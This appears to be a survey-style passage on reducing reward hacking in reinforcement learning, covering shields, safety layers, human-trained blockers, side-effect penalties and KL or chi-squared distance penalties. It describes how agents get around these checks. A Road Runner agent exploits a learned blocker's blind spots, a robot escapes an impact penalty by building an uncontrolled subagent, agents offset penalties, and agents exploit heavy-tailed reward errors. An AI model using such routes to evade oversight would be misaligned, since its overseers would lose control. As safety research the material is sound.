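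Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has had few applications in reinforcement learning research despite its well-developed theory. Their library addresses one reason, a lack of software connecting the tools that compute shields to the tools that train agents. Designers still have to supply the model used to compute the shield, except in a family of small grid worlds for which the library generates it.

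### The safety layer

A shield of this kind suits problems with a limited number of states and actions, but a robot's motor command can take any value in a range. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed a safety layer for commands like these. The layer changes each unsafe command by the smallest amount that makes it safe.

The layer keeps measured quantities, such as a temperature or a distance to a wall, within limits. It first needs to predict how a command will change them. If c(s) is the current value of such a quantity, the predicted value after action a is

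c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

where g(s) is the output of a small neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the command affects the quantity. The prediction is linear in the action, but g can vary with the state in complicated ways. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions before the agent started learning.

The layer then looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal μ whose predicted value doesn't exceed the limit C. Because the prediction is linear, the answer is a short formula:

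λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − C) / (g · g))

a = μ − λg

If the proposed action is within the limit, λ is zero and the action stays the same. Otherwise, the formula moves the action just far enough to meet the limit. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes it again at every step instead of adjusting it over many episodes.

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1 in one step. The agent proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. The formula gives λ = (0.1 + 0.85 − 0.9) / 0.01 = 5, so the layer reduces the velocity to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the ball moves to its limit of 0.9.

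The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so it needs a safety margin before the limit when an object can't stop immediately. In the ball tasks, Dalal and colleagues set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9, inside walls at 0 and 1.

The safety layer was tested on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, with ten agents trained on each. No agent with a safety layer violated a constraint. Penalties for coming close to a wall were also tested, with six widths for the penalized zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in violations, and the best width differed from task to task. On the spaceship tasks, only agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

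The agents in these tasks had nothing to gain by breaking the rule, because the targets lay inside the walls and hitting a wall ended the episode. The results show that the layer can prevent accidents during exploration, but not whether it can stop an agent that earns more by crossing the limit. The layer may also struggle with harder control problems. When Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tried it on a simulated four-rotor drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*, the agents failed to converge.

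### Why the reward stays wrong

Shields and safety layers are designed to change an agent's actions as little as possible, so the agent can still pursue its reward through any permitted action. In the boat race, a shield that limits collisions would not stop the slow loop, because the loop causes no collisions.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two ways to get a safe agent lead to the same long-run return. One is to search directly for the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. The other is to train an ordinary agent behind a perfect filter and keep the filter on afterwards. A perfect filter replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever.

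Any policy that runs behind the filter behaves like some safe policy, and the filter never alters a policy that is already safe. Filtered policies and safe policies can therefore achieve the same returns, including the same maximum. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules and the filter don't change over time.

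Oh and colleagues present this as good news for performance, since many researchers believe that filtering limits what an agent can achieve. But "best" means best by the reward the designer supplied. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the theorem guarantees that ideal training finds the permitted policy with the highest proxy reward, even if that policy relies on an exploit the rule allows.

Perfect filters are rarely available, so Oh and colleagues trained approximate ones for a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. The more reliable filter simulates each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepts the action only if the car can then come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other filter, which needs less computation and relies on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods.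 Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as agents trained without one.

### Snake: agents that depend on their shield

Keeping the filter on forever may be impractical, so it matters whether an agent learns to behave well without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. A head-on collision is a tie.

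Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield during play, because an exhaustive shield for this game would need to cover an enormous number of positions. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the probability of a crash for each exit at the next junction. It then blocks exits whose crash probability is above a threshold, but always leaves at least one open. Calculating these probabilities 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case.

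One agent trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty of 100 points for losing, and three trained behind shields. One shield only blocked exits with a crash risk above 1 percent. The other two were "informed" shields, which also deducted 100 points for each blocked exit so that the agent could learn which choices were dangerous. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict 1 percent shield.

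| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, training made little difference, and chance alone could explain a gap of 19 wins in 1,000 games. Without the shield, the agent that had trained without one won at least 94 more games than any of the others. It had experienced crashes and learned to avoid them, whereas the shielded agents had relied on the shield to prevent them.

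The penalties for blocked exits helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalties was the reason. An informed shield penalizes a choice that might lead to a crash several steps later, while an unshielded agent loses points for the crash itself, and the link between the choice and the crash may be hard to learn. In an earlier experiment with a more cautious agent, training with the strict informed shield clearly reduced crashes once the shield was removed, but the agent trained without a shield still crashed less.

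All three shielded agents won mainly by cutting off the other snake so that it crashed into them, rather than by collecting apples. The designers had built the reward to encourage this, so it was not reward gaming. But the shield's rule covered only crashes by the agent's own head. If the designers had wanted the snakes to compete for apples without attacking each other, the shield would still have allowed this strategy and made it safer for the agent.

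### Removing the shield gradually

Carr and colleagues found that agents could do well after losing their shield. They tested this on six grid problems in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and reward is rare. For example, an agent has to avoid patrolling robots or cross a field of traps without knowing exactly where it is.

Shields helped these agents find the reward. In the field of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In the problem with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent gave up the task and stayed in a corner that the robots could not reach. It scored about −100, while the best policy would have scored 991.

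Carr and colleagues then switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes and continued training. They removed it either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of violations across the six problems over 5,000 episodes, with at most one counted per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
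|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Agents performed almost as well when the shield was gradually removed as when they kept it. Even after sudden removal, they earned more than agents that had never had a shield, because they already knew where the reward was.

Differences in method explain some of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. In Snake, Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield and tested the agents without further training. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was removed, so the agents could experience the penalties it had kept from them. The grid problems were also so hard without a shield that the unshielded agents were a weak comparison. A temporary shield can therefore give an agent a good start, but after its removal only the reward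 discourages the behaviour it blocked. If that behaviour earned more reward, as an exploit does, further training would tend to bring it back.

### Penalizing the filter's corrections

Designers can also discourage an agent from relying on its filter by charging it for each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight path, with more reward the closer it stayed to the path. Their filter uses a model to plan 20 steps ahead and changes the drone's commands only when it needs to. The agent trained on

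r − α‖u − u′‖²

where u is the command it proposed, u′ is the command the filter sent to the drone, and α is a penalty weight. An agent that strays slightly over the line pays little, and one that proposes something reckless pays a lot.

Breaking the rule earned more reward in this task because the permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would leave the area. Without any filter or penalty, agents violated a constraint on 83 percent of training steps. The best of several fixed penalties for violations only reduced this to 67 percent. Agents trained with the filter still violated constraints on about 0.2 percent of steps, because the designers had softened the limits slightly to keep the filter's calculations solvable. In the final tests, with the filter on, no agent violated a constraint.

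The next table shows what happened to the return, out of a possible 250, when the researchers removed the filter after training.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With low penalty weights, the agents performed best behind the filter and could barely fly without it. At a weight of 10 or more, the average return was the same with or without the filter. Every agent still violated the constraints once the filter was removed, although higher weights led to fewer violations. The designer therefore still has to choose a penalty weight, one large enough to prevent dependence on the filter without reducing reward too much.

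Most work from 2026 treats the filter as necessary at deployment. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a policy trained behind a shield doesn't inherit the shield's guarantee. *FAITH* (2026) trains a robot's policy only to maximize return, with no safety term in the reward, and deploys it with a learned filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does the same for robots that compete with each other, and treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Its agents experience the effects of the filter's corrections and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary ones.

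### A human overseer and a blocker

A designer without a model of the environment can ask a person to judge the agent's actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. The agents and classifiers were simple by current standards, but the study directly tested filtering against an exploit that earned the agent more reward.

A person watched the game at reduced speed for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something unacceptable, the person blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. Saunders and colleagues then trained a classifier, called a Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, at full speed. They set its threshold low to avoid missing harmful actions, even if that meant blocking some harmless ones.

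Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each game. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not die on the first level.

For comparison, they trained other agents with the penalty but without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest return an agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. This should have removed any problem with the penalty's size. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

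In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. They looked at how often the agent with the Blocker attempted a catastrophe, which indicates what it would have done if nothing had stopped it. They then switched off the agent's learning, its randomness or both.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
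| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, but removing the randomness from its choices did not, so random choices were not the main cause. As the agent mastered the game, it stopped entering the forbidden zone and was no longer reminded of the penalty, while further updates to its network gradually erased what it had learned. Even after it played well, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A heavier penalty would not have solved this, but stopping the agent's learning when that probability was low might have, since the agent made no attempts with both learning and randomness switched off.

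With the Blocker, agents in the two simpler games, Pong and Space Invaders, caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### The exploit that got past the blocker

Road Runner was a harder test. The player controls a bird that runs from a coyote, eats birdseed for points and loses a life if the coyote touches it. Earlier researchers had found that agents learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment sends the bird back to repeat part of the first level. It earns more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Banning first-level deaths would remove this exploit if the Blocker recognized every way of dying.

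At first, the ban kept deaths rare. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still stopping the usual exploit but that the agent had found another. The agent ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker misjudged this position because it looked so different from the training examples.

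The agent tried many actions, and those that the Blocker missed and that earned points became more common. Training thus worked as a search for the Blocker's errors, even though the agent had no plan to deceive it. Learned detectors of cheating in language models have the same problem. In Pong, the agent would have gained nothing from the Blocker's errors, because the game gives no reward for entering the forbidden zone.

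The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled ones. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for agents with no oversight. Much of the problem had therefore come from labelling mistakes. But agents still died once every 10,000 frames on average, and the researchers could correct the labels only because they had noticed the exploit.

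### How much labour oversight takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs to spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. The untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, so the total came to just over four hours.

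That took little time only because the agent behaved badly so often. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days of continuous watching, even though the rule was simply to stay away from the bottom of the screen. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the watching would take at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge.

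They suggest several ways to reduce the labour, such as calling the person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, or using agents that seek out catastrophes early. Calling the person this way might have caught the bird at the top of the screen. Otherwise, a person working at the pace of the Pong experiment would have needed about 148 days of watching to reach the 16-millionth frame, where the new exploit appeared.

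## Penalties that do not name the exploit

Collision penalties, shields and learned blockers all need someone to describe, demonstrate or label what the agent must not do. Two groups of methods are meant to avoid this by penalizing a general property of behaviour. Side-effect penalties discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires, and distance penalties discourage it from departing from a policy the designer already trusts. Either could stop an exploit nobody had foreseen, provided that exploits have the penalized property and good solutions mostly don't.

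### Measuring a side effect

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build a side-effect penalty from two parts: a baseline state to compare the world with, and a measure d of how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where β is a weight. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the charge. Walking through a vase saves only a few steps, so there the charge should win.

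Instead of counting changed cells, as the SafeLife penalty did, Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent can still reach. In a world without randomness, the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor. It is zero if there is no route. Relative reachability is the average loss of access across all states:

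d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In one test world, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing it down into a corner is quickest, but the box can never come out. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but makes far fewer states unreachable, so the penalty is smaller.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalize changes in how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward i the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent trains on

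r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

These penalties are based on the idea that breaking equipment or trapping a box makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer failed to write down. In one gridworld, five random auxiliary functions were enough to stop the agent from trapping a box.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. But the formula also discourages useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

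### Offsetting and the choice of baseline

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the penalized agent takes the dish off the belt.

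An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but creates another. In a second test, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect its 50 points and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

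Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step on which the world differs from the baseline, and 20 steps remain. An agent that rescues the vase and then leaves it alone ends with 50 − 40 = 10 points. One that puts it back after three steps ends with 50 − 6 = 44.

Turner and colleagues address this with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent now loses 2 points once for rescuing the vase, leaving 48. Putting it back is a new deviation, so the agent loses another 2 and earns nothing. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase just put back on the belt is still intact. Both groups therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing for some time after each choice.

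The table shows which tests an agent passed with discounted relative reachability and each baseline.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Rescue the vase and leave it | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Pass | Pass | Pass |

On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test. Agents with the badly designed penalties scored 0 on both, so the penalties caused the behaviour that the tests were designed to detect. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β separately for each test, keeping whichever of eight values scored best on the true objective, which a designer can't do without being able to measure that objective.

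Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, adding a person to avoid and an off-switch to leave alone. AUP passed all five when it had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step ahead, which misses most of what the agent gains by staying on. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, but they used it with an inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices, so the baseline seems to matter more than whether the penalty counts states or goals.

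Doing nothing can itself be harmful, which makes it a flawed standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled AUP to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states, without telling the agent that green cells mattered. They used a single auxiliary reward, which was the output of a neural network trained to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number.

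They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Side effects here mean disturbance of the green patterns.

| Task | Reward relative to no penalty | Side effects relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creating patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |

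No weight of the cell-counting penalty had given both high reward and low damage on tasks like pattern creation with spawners. Turner and colleagues included a similar penalty in their comparison, and agents trained with it usually earned no reward on pattern creation with spawners. On the three tasks without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects about as well as AUP or better, but its agents earned less reward.

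The researchers trained the AUP agents on sets of eight levels and scored them on those same levels. In a separate sweep, side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels, though they stayed below those of unpenalized agents. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one unexpectedly made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the penalty may partly work as reward shaping, since the agents sometimes learned faster with it.

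The agents' behavior still depended on the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, so that agents learned the task before the penalty became large. With a final weight of 0.5 the agents became more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving. In the earlier gridworlds, the weight λ above which the agent won't finish the task can be calculated from the penalty formula. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero. The fraction in the penalty is then 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ, and it never finishes if λ is above 1.

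Side-effect penalties can limit the damage done by an agent with a flawed reward, but many exploits do no lasting damage. The boat that circles the lagoon changes little, since the targets reappear and it can still go anywhere on the course, so a side-effect penalty would be small. AUP would give a larger penalty to a boat that finished the race, because crossing the finish line leaves it unable to pursue any other goal.

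### Escaping the charge with a subagent

Stuart Armstrong describes a more deliberate escape in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A robot earns reward when any robot presses a blue button, and its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one. With an inaction baseline and a heavy penalty for becoming more able to reach the red button, the robot must take a 28-turn detour.

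The robot can also build a second robot, a subagent, from nearby parts and send it along the direct route, which takes 9 turns. The penalty measures only what the first robot could do, and that robot has stayed where it was. If it can build the subagent in fewer than 19 turns without incurring a penalty, this is the better plan. But it must give up control of the subagent, because if it could order the subagent to press the red button, its own ability would rise and the penalty would apply.

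A stepwise baseline is easier to escape, because the penalty is zero whenever the first robot does nothing. The first robot programs the subagent to wait two turns and then act freely. The first robot's ability to reach the red button does not change during construction. Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing from then on and incurs no penalty, whatever the subagent does. Simulating longer periods of inaction constrains the subagent somewhat, because the subagent has to preserve the first robot's measured ability in those simulations.

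Armstrong's general point is that an agent can lower these penalties by restricting its own future actions, with or without a subagent, because the penalties are defined by what the agent could do in future. For example, a robot that somehow prevented itself from turning could walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer reach the button.

One reply is to count the subagent's abilities too. That requires a definition of a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that a usable one exists, since a boulder set rolling towards the blue button would have the same effect. Another reply is to use the agent's main reward as the auxiliary one and penalize only gains in the ability to earn it. An agent that restricted itself to disguise this ability would then also hinder its own pursuit of reward. But the penalty would still be zero whenever the agent did nothing, and the agent could time the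 subagent's completion so that it never looked like a gain.

In Armstrong's examples, a subagent lets an agent become more powerful than the penalty is meant to allow, but a penalty for becoming weaker still works. The agents in the gridworld tests could only move, push things or wait, so those tests provide no evidence for or against the subagent argument.

More recent work has not settled whether side-effect penalties work for more capable agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes them as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent's situation to be fully observable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight λ during operation, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes the need to search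 for a weight, but the adjustment depends on feedback about which outcomes were undesirable.

### Charging for distance from a trusted policy

A designer who already has a policy that behaves acceptably can charge the agent for leaving it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent produces behaviour x with probability π(x) and the trusted policy produces it with probability π₀(x), the divergence is

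KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The divergence between the agent's policy and the trusted policy is zero when the two are identical and grows as the agent favours behaviour that the trusted policy rarely shows. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus β times this divergence.

Developers of language models use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements of answers. The trusted policy is the language model before RLHF. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the language model giving the kinds of answers that the reward model scores reliably. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers now leave the penalty out.

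The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

The agent's policy is the trusted policy reweighted by reward. Suppose the trusted policy for the boat race comes from human players who finish 99 of every 100 races and loop in the lagoon in the other. As before, finishing earns 100 points and looping earns 120. If we treat each race as a single choice, the boat's best policy depends on β as follows.

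| β | Share of races spent looping |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 2 | 99.6% |

If the human players had never looped, the boat would never loop at any β, even for 320 points. No fixed collision penalty could do that. The designer also would not have needed to know about the lagoon.

The same arithmetic applies to legitimate shortcuts. If humans had taken one worth 120 points in one race out of 100, the boat would adopt it at exactly the rates in the table, and if nobody had ever taken it, the boat never would. *GARDO* (2025), on image-generating models, notes more generally that when the trusted policy assigns two outputs equal probability, only the proxy reward distinguishes them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training language models with automatically checked answers, proves that a KL penalty limits how far the probability of reward hacking can move from its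 starting value, but the penalty is computed without any information about which answers are correct.

### A proxy that works until the agent optimizes it

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a trusted policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the behaviour those designers have in mind. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

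In their traffic example, self-driving cars block an on-ramp. Average speed is a reasonable proxy with ordinary human driving, because higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. That correlation breaks down when the self-driving cars stop on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers almost never do.

This definition is more permissive than the one Skalse and colleagues use, under which almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. It allows the proxy to be wildly wrong in places the trusted policy rarely goes, and it yields a guarantee. Let ΔP be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the trusted policy and ΔT its gain in true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy. Then

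ΔT ≥ (1/r) · (ΔP − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between the two policies. The bound requires that the agent never visits a state or takes an action that has zero probability under the trusted policy.

Suppose r = 0.6 and an agent has raised its proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.21, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.88)/0.6 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the agent strayed further to get the same proxy gain and χ² is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.6)/0.6 = −1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². A designer needs to know r to get the multiple from the theorem, and measuring r requires some access to the true reward.

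### Why the states matter

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the action probabilities of the trained policy with those of a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Small differences in action probabilities can add up to large differences in which states an agent reaches.

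Laidlaw and colleagues' clearest case is a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the trusted policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift barely affects a penalty on differences in actions, but it does increase a penalty on differences in states. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on true reward like theirs.

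The reason for preferring χ² to KL is that it rises faster when the trained policy does something the trusted policy rarely does. If the trusted policy loops the boat in 1 percent of races and the trained policy loops it in every race, KL is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If the trusted policy's rate is 0.01 percent instead, KL doubles to 9.2, while χ² rises to 9,999.

An agent's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the ORPO algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the trusted policy's. It uses that network's output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

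| Setting | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

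For the chatbot, a whole answer counts as one action, so a penalty on actions is the same as a penalty on occupancy. A larger reward model stood in for the chatbot's true objective.

Every agent trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the trusted policy, and the occupancy penalty reversed that in every setting. For traffic and glucose, the penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. For pandemic policy, it achieved only 11 percent. The agent stopped gaming its reward there, but it stayed close to a mediocre policy when a far better one existed.

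These results use the best penalty weight for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. They also report that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the action penalties, which should make it safer to choose a weight without knowing the true reward. Some variants were erratic. A KL penalty on states alone had a respectable median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong.

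### When extreme rewards are cheap

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. An agent can then raise its average proxy reward without limit by occasionally producing an output that the proxy vastly overrates, while otherwise behaving almost exactly like the trusted policy.

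Suppose that under the trusted policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. An agent can gain about 10 points on average by earning more than 1,000 points in 1 percent of its attempts, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.15. It can get the same average gain by earning more than a million points in one attempt out of 100,000, which gives a divergence of only about 0.0003. By seeking ever rarer and larger errors in the reward, the agent can make the penalty negligible while the true value of its behaviour stays the same.

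If the chance of a reward above t shrinks exponentially, as e^−t, the same two strategies each require a divergence of about 10, so going for rarer errors does not reduce the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed in this way and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true quality, provided true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit.

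A χ² penalty resists the heavy-tailed strategy in this example because the divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million as the agent moves to the rarer error. More generally, an agent's proxy gain can't exceed √χ² standard deviations, so the strategy can evade the penalty only if the reward has infinite variance.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these in 1 percent of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to have been a problem for these models. But the researchers expect that errors in practice depend on quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

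### What the trusted policy has to supply

A distance penalty is only as good as the reference policy it measures distance from. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes that policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. Human drivers and existing chatbots can supply such a policy, but there may be none for a new kind of machine. If the reference policy already games the reward, the penalty does not discourage the agent from doing the same.

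Often the designer has only a learned imitation of the trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that an agent can exploit the imitator's uncertainty, because the imitator still gives some small probability to strange actions it has never seen. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action little probability unless it is confident that the trusted policy would take it, and sums up the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". This rule may leave the agent with no acceptable action, in which case the agent has to ask a person for help.

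Follow-up work has been more cautious. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak and train agents against the least favourable true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. The result resembles ORPO with a different weight. For a proxy with a standard deviation of 1 and r = 0.3, ORPO's weight is 0.95 and theirs is 3.2. Their agents had better worst-case returns than ORPO's in all five settings, which is the measure they were trained for, but they also earned more on average across a wide range of correlations. The least favourable reward can be arbitrarily bad in states the trusted policy never visits, so this approach treats all such states as potentially disastrous.

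*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports that caution theoretically. It proves that a highly capable agent maximizing a proxy will do catastrophic harm unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. But even a crude proxy can produce some improvement if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to the policies that would be best if nothing were known about the true objective.

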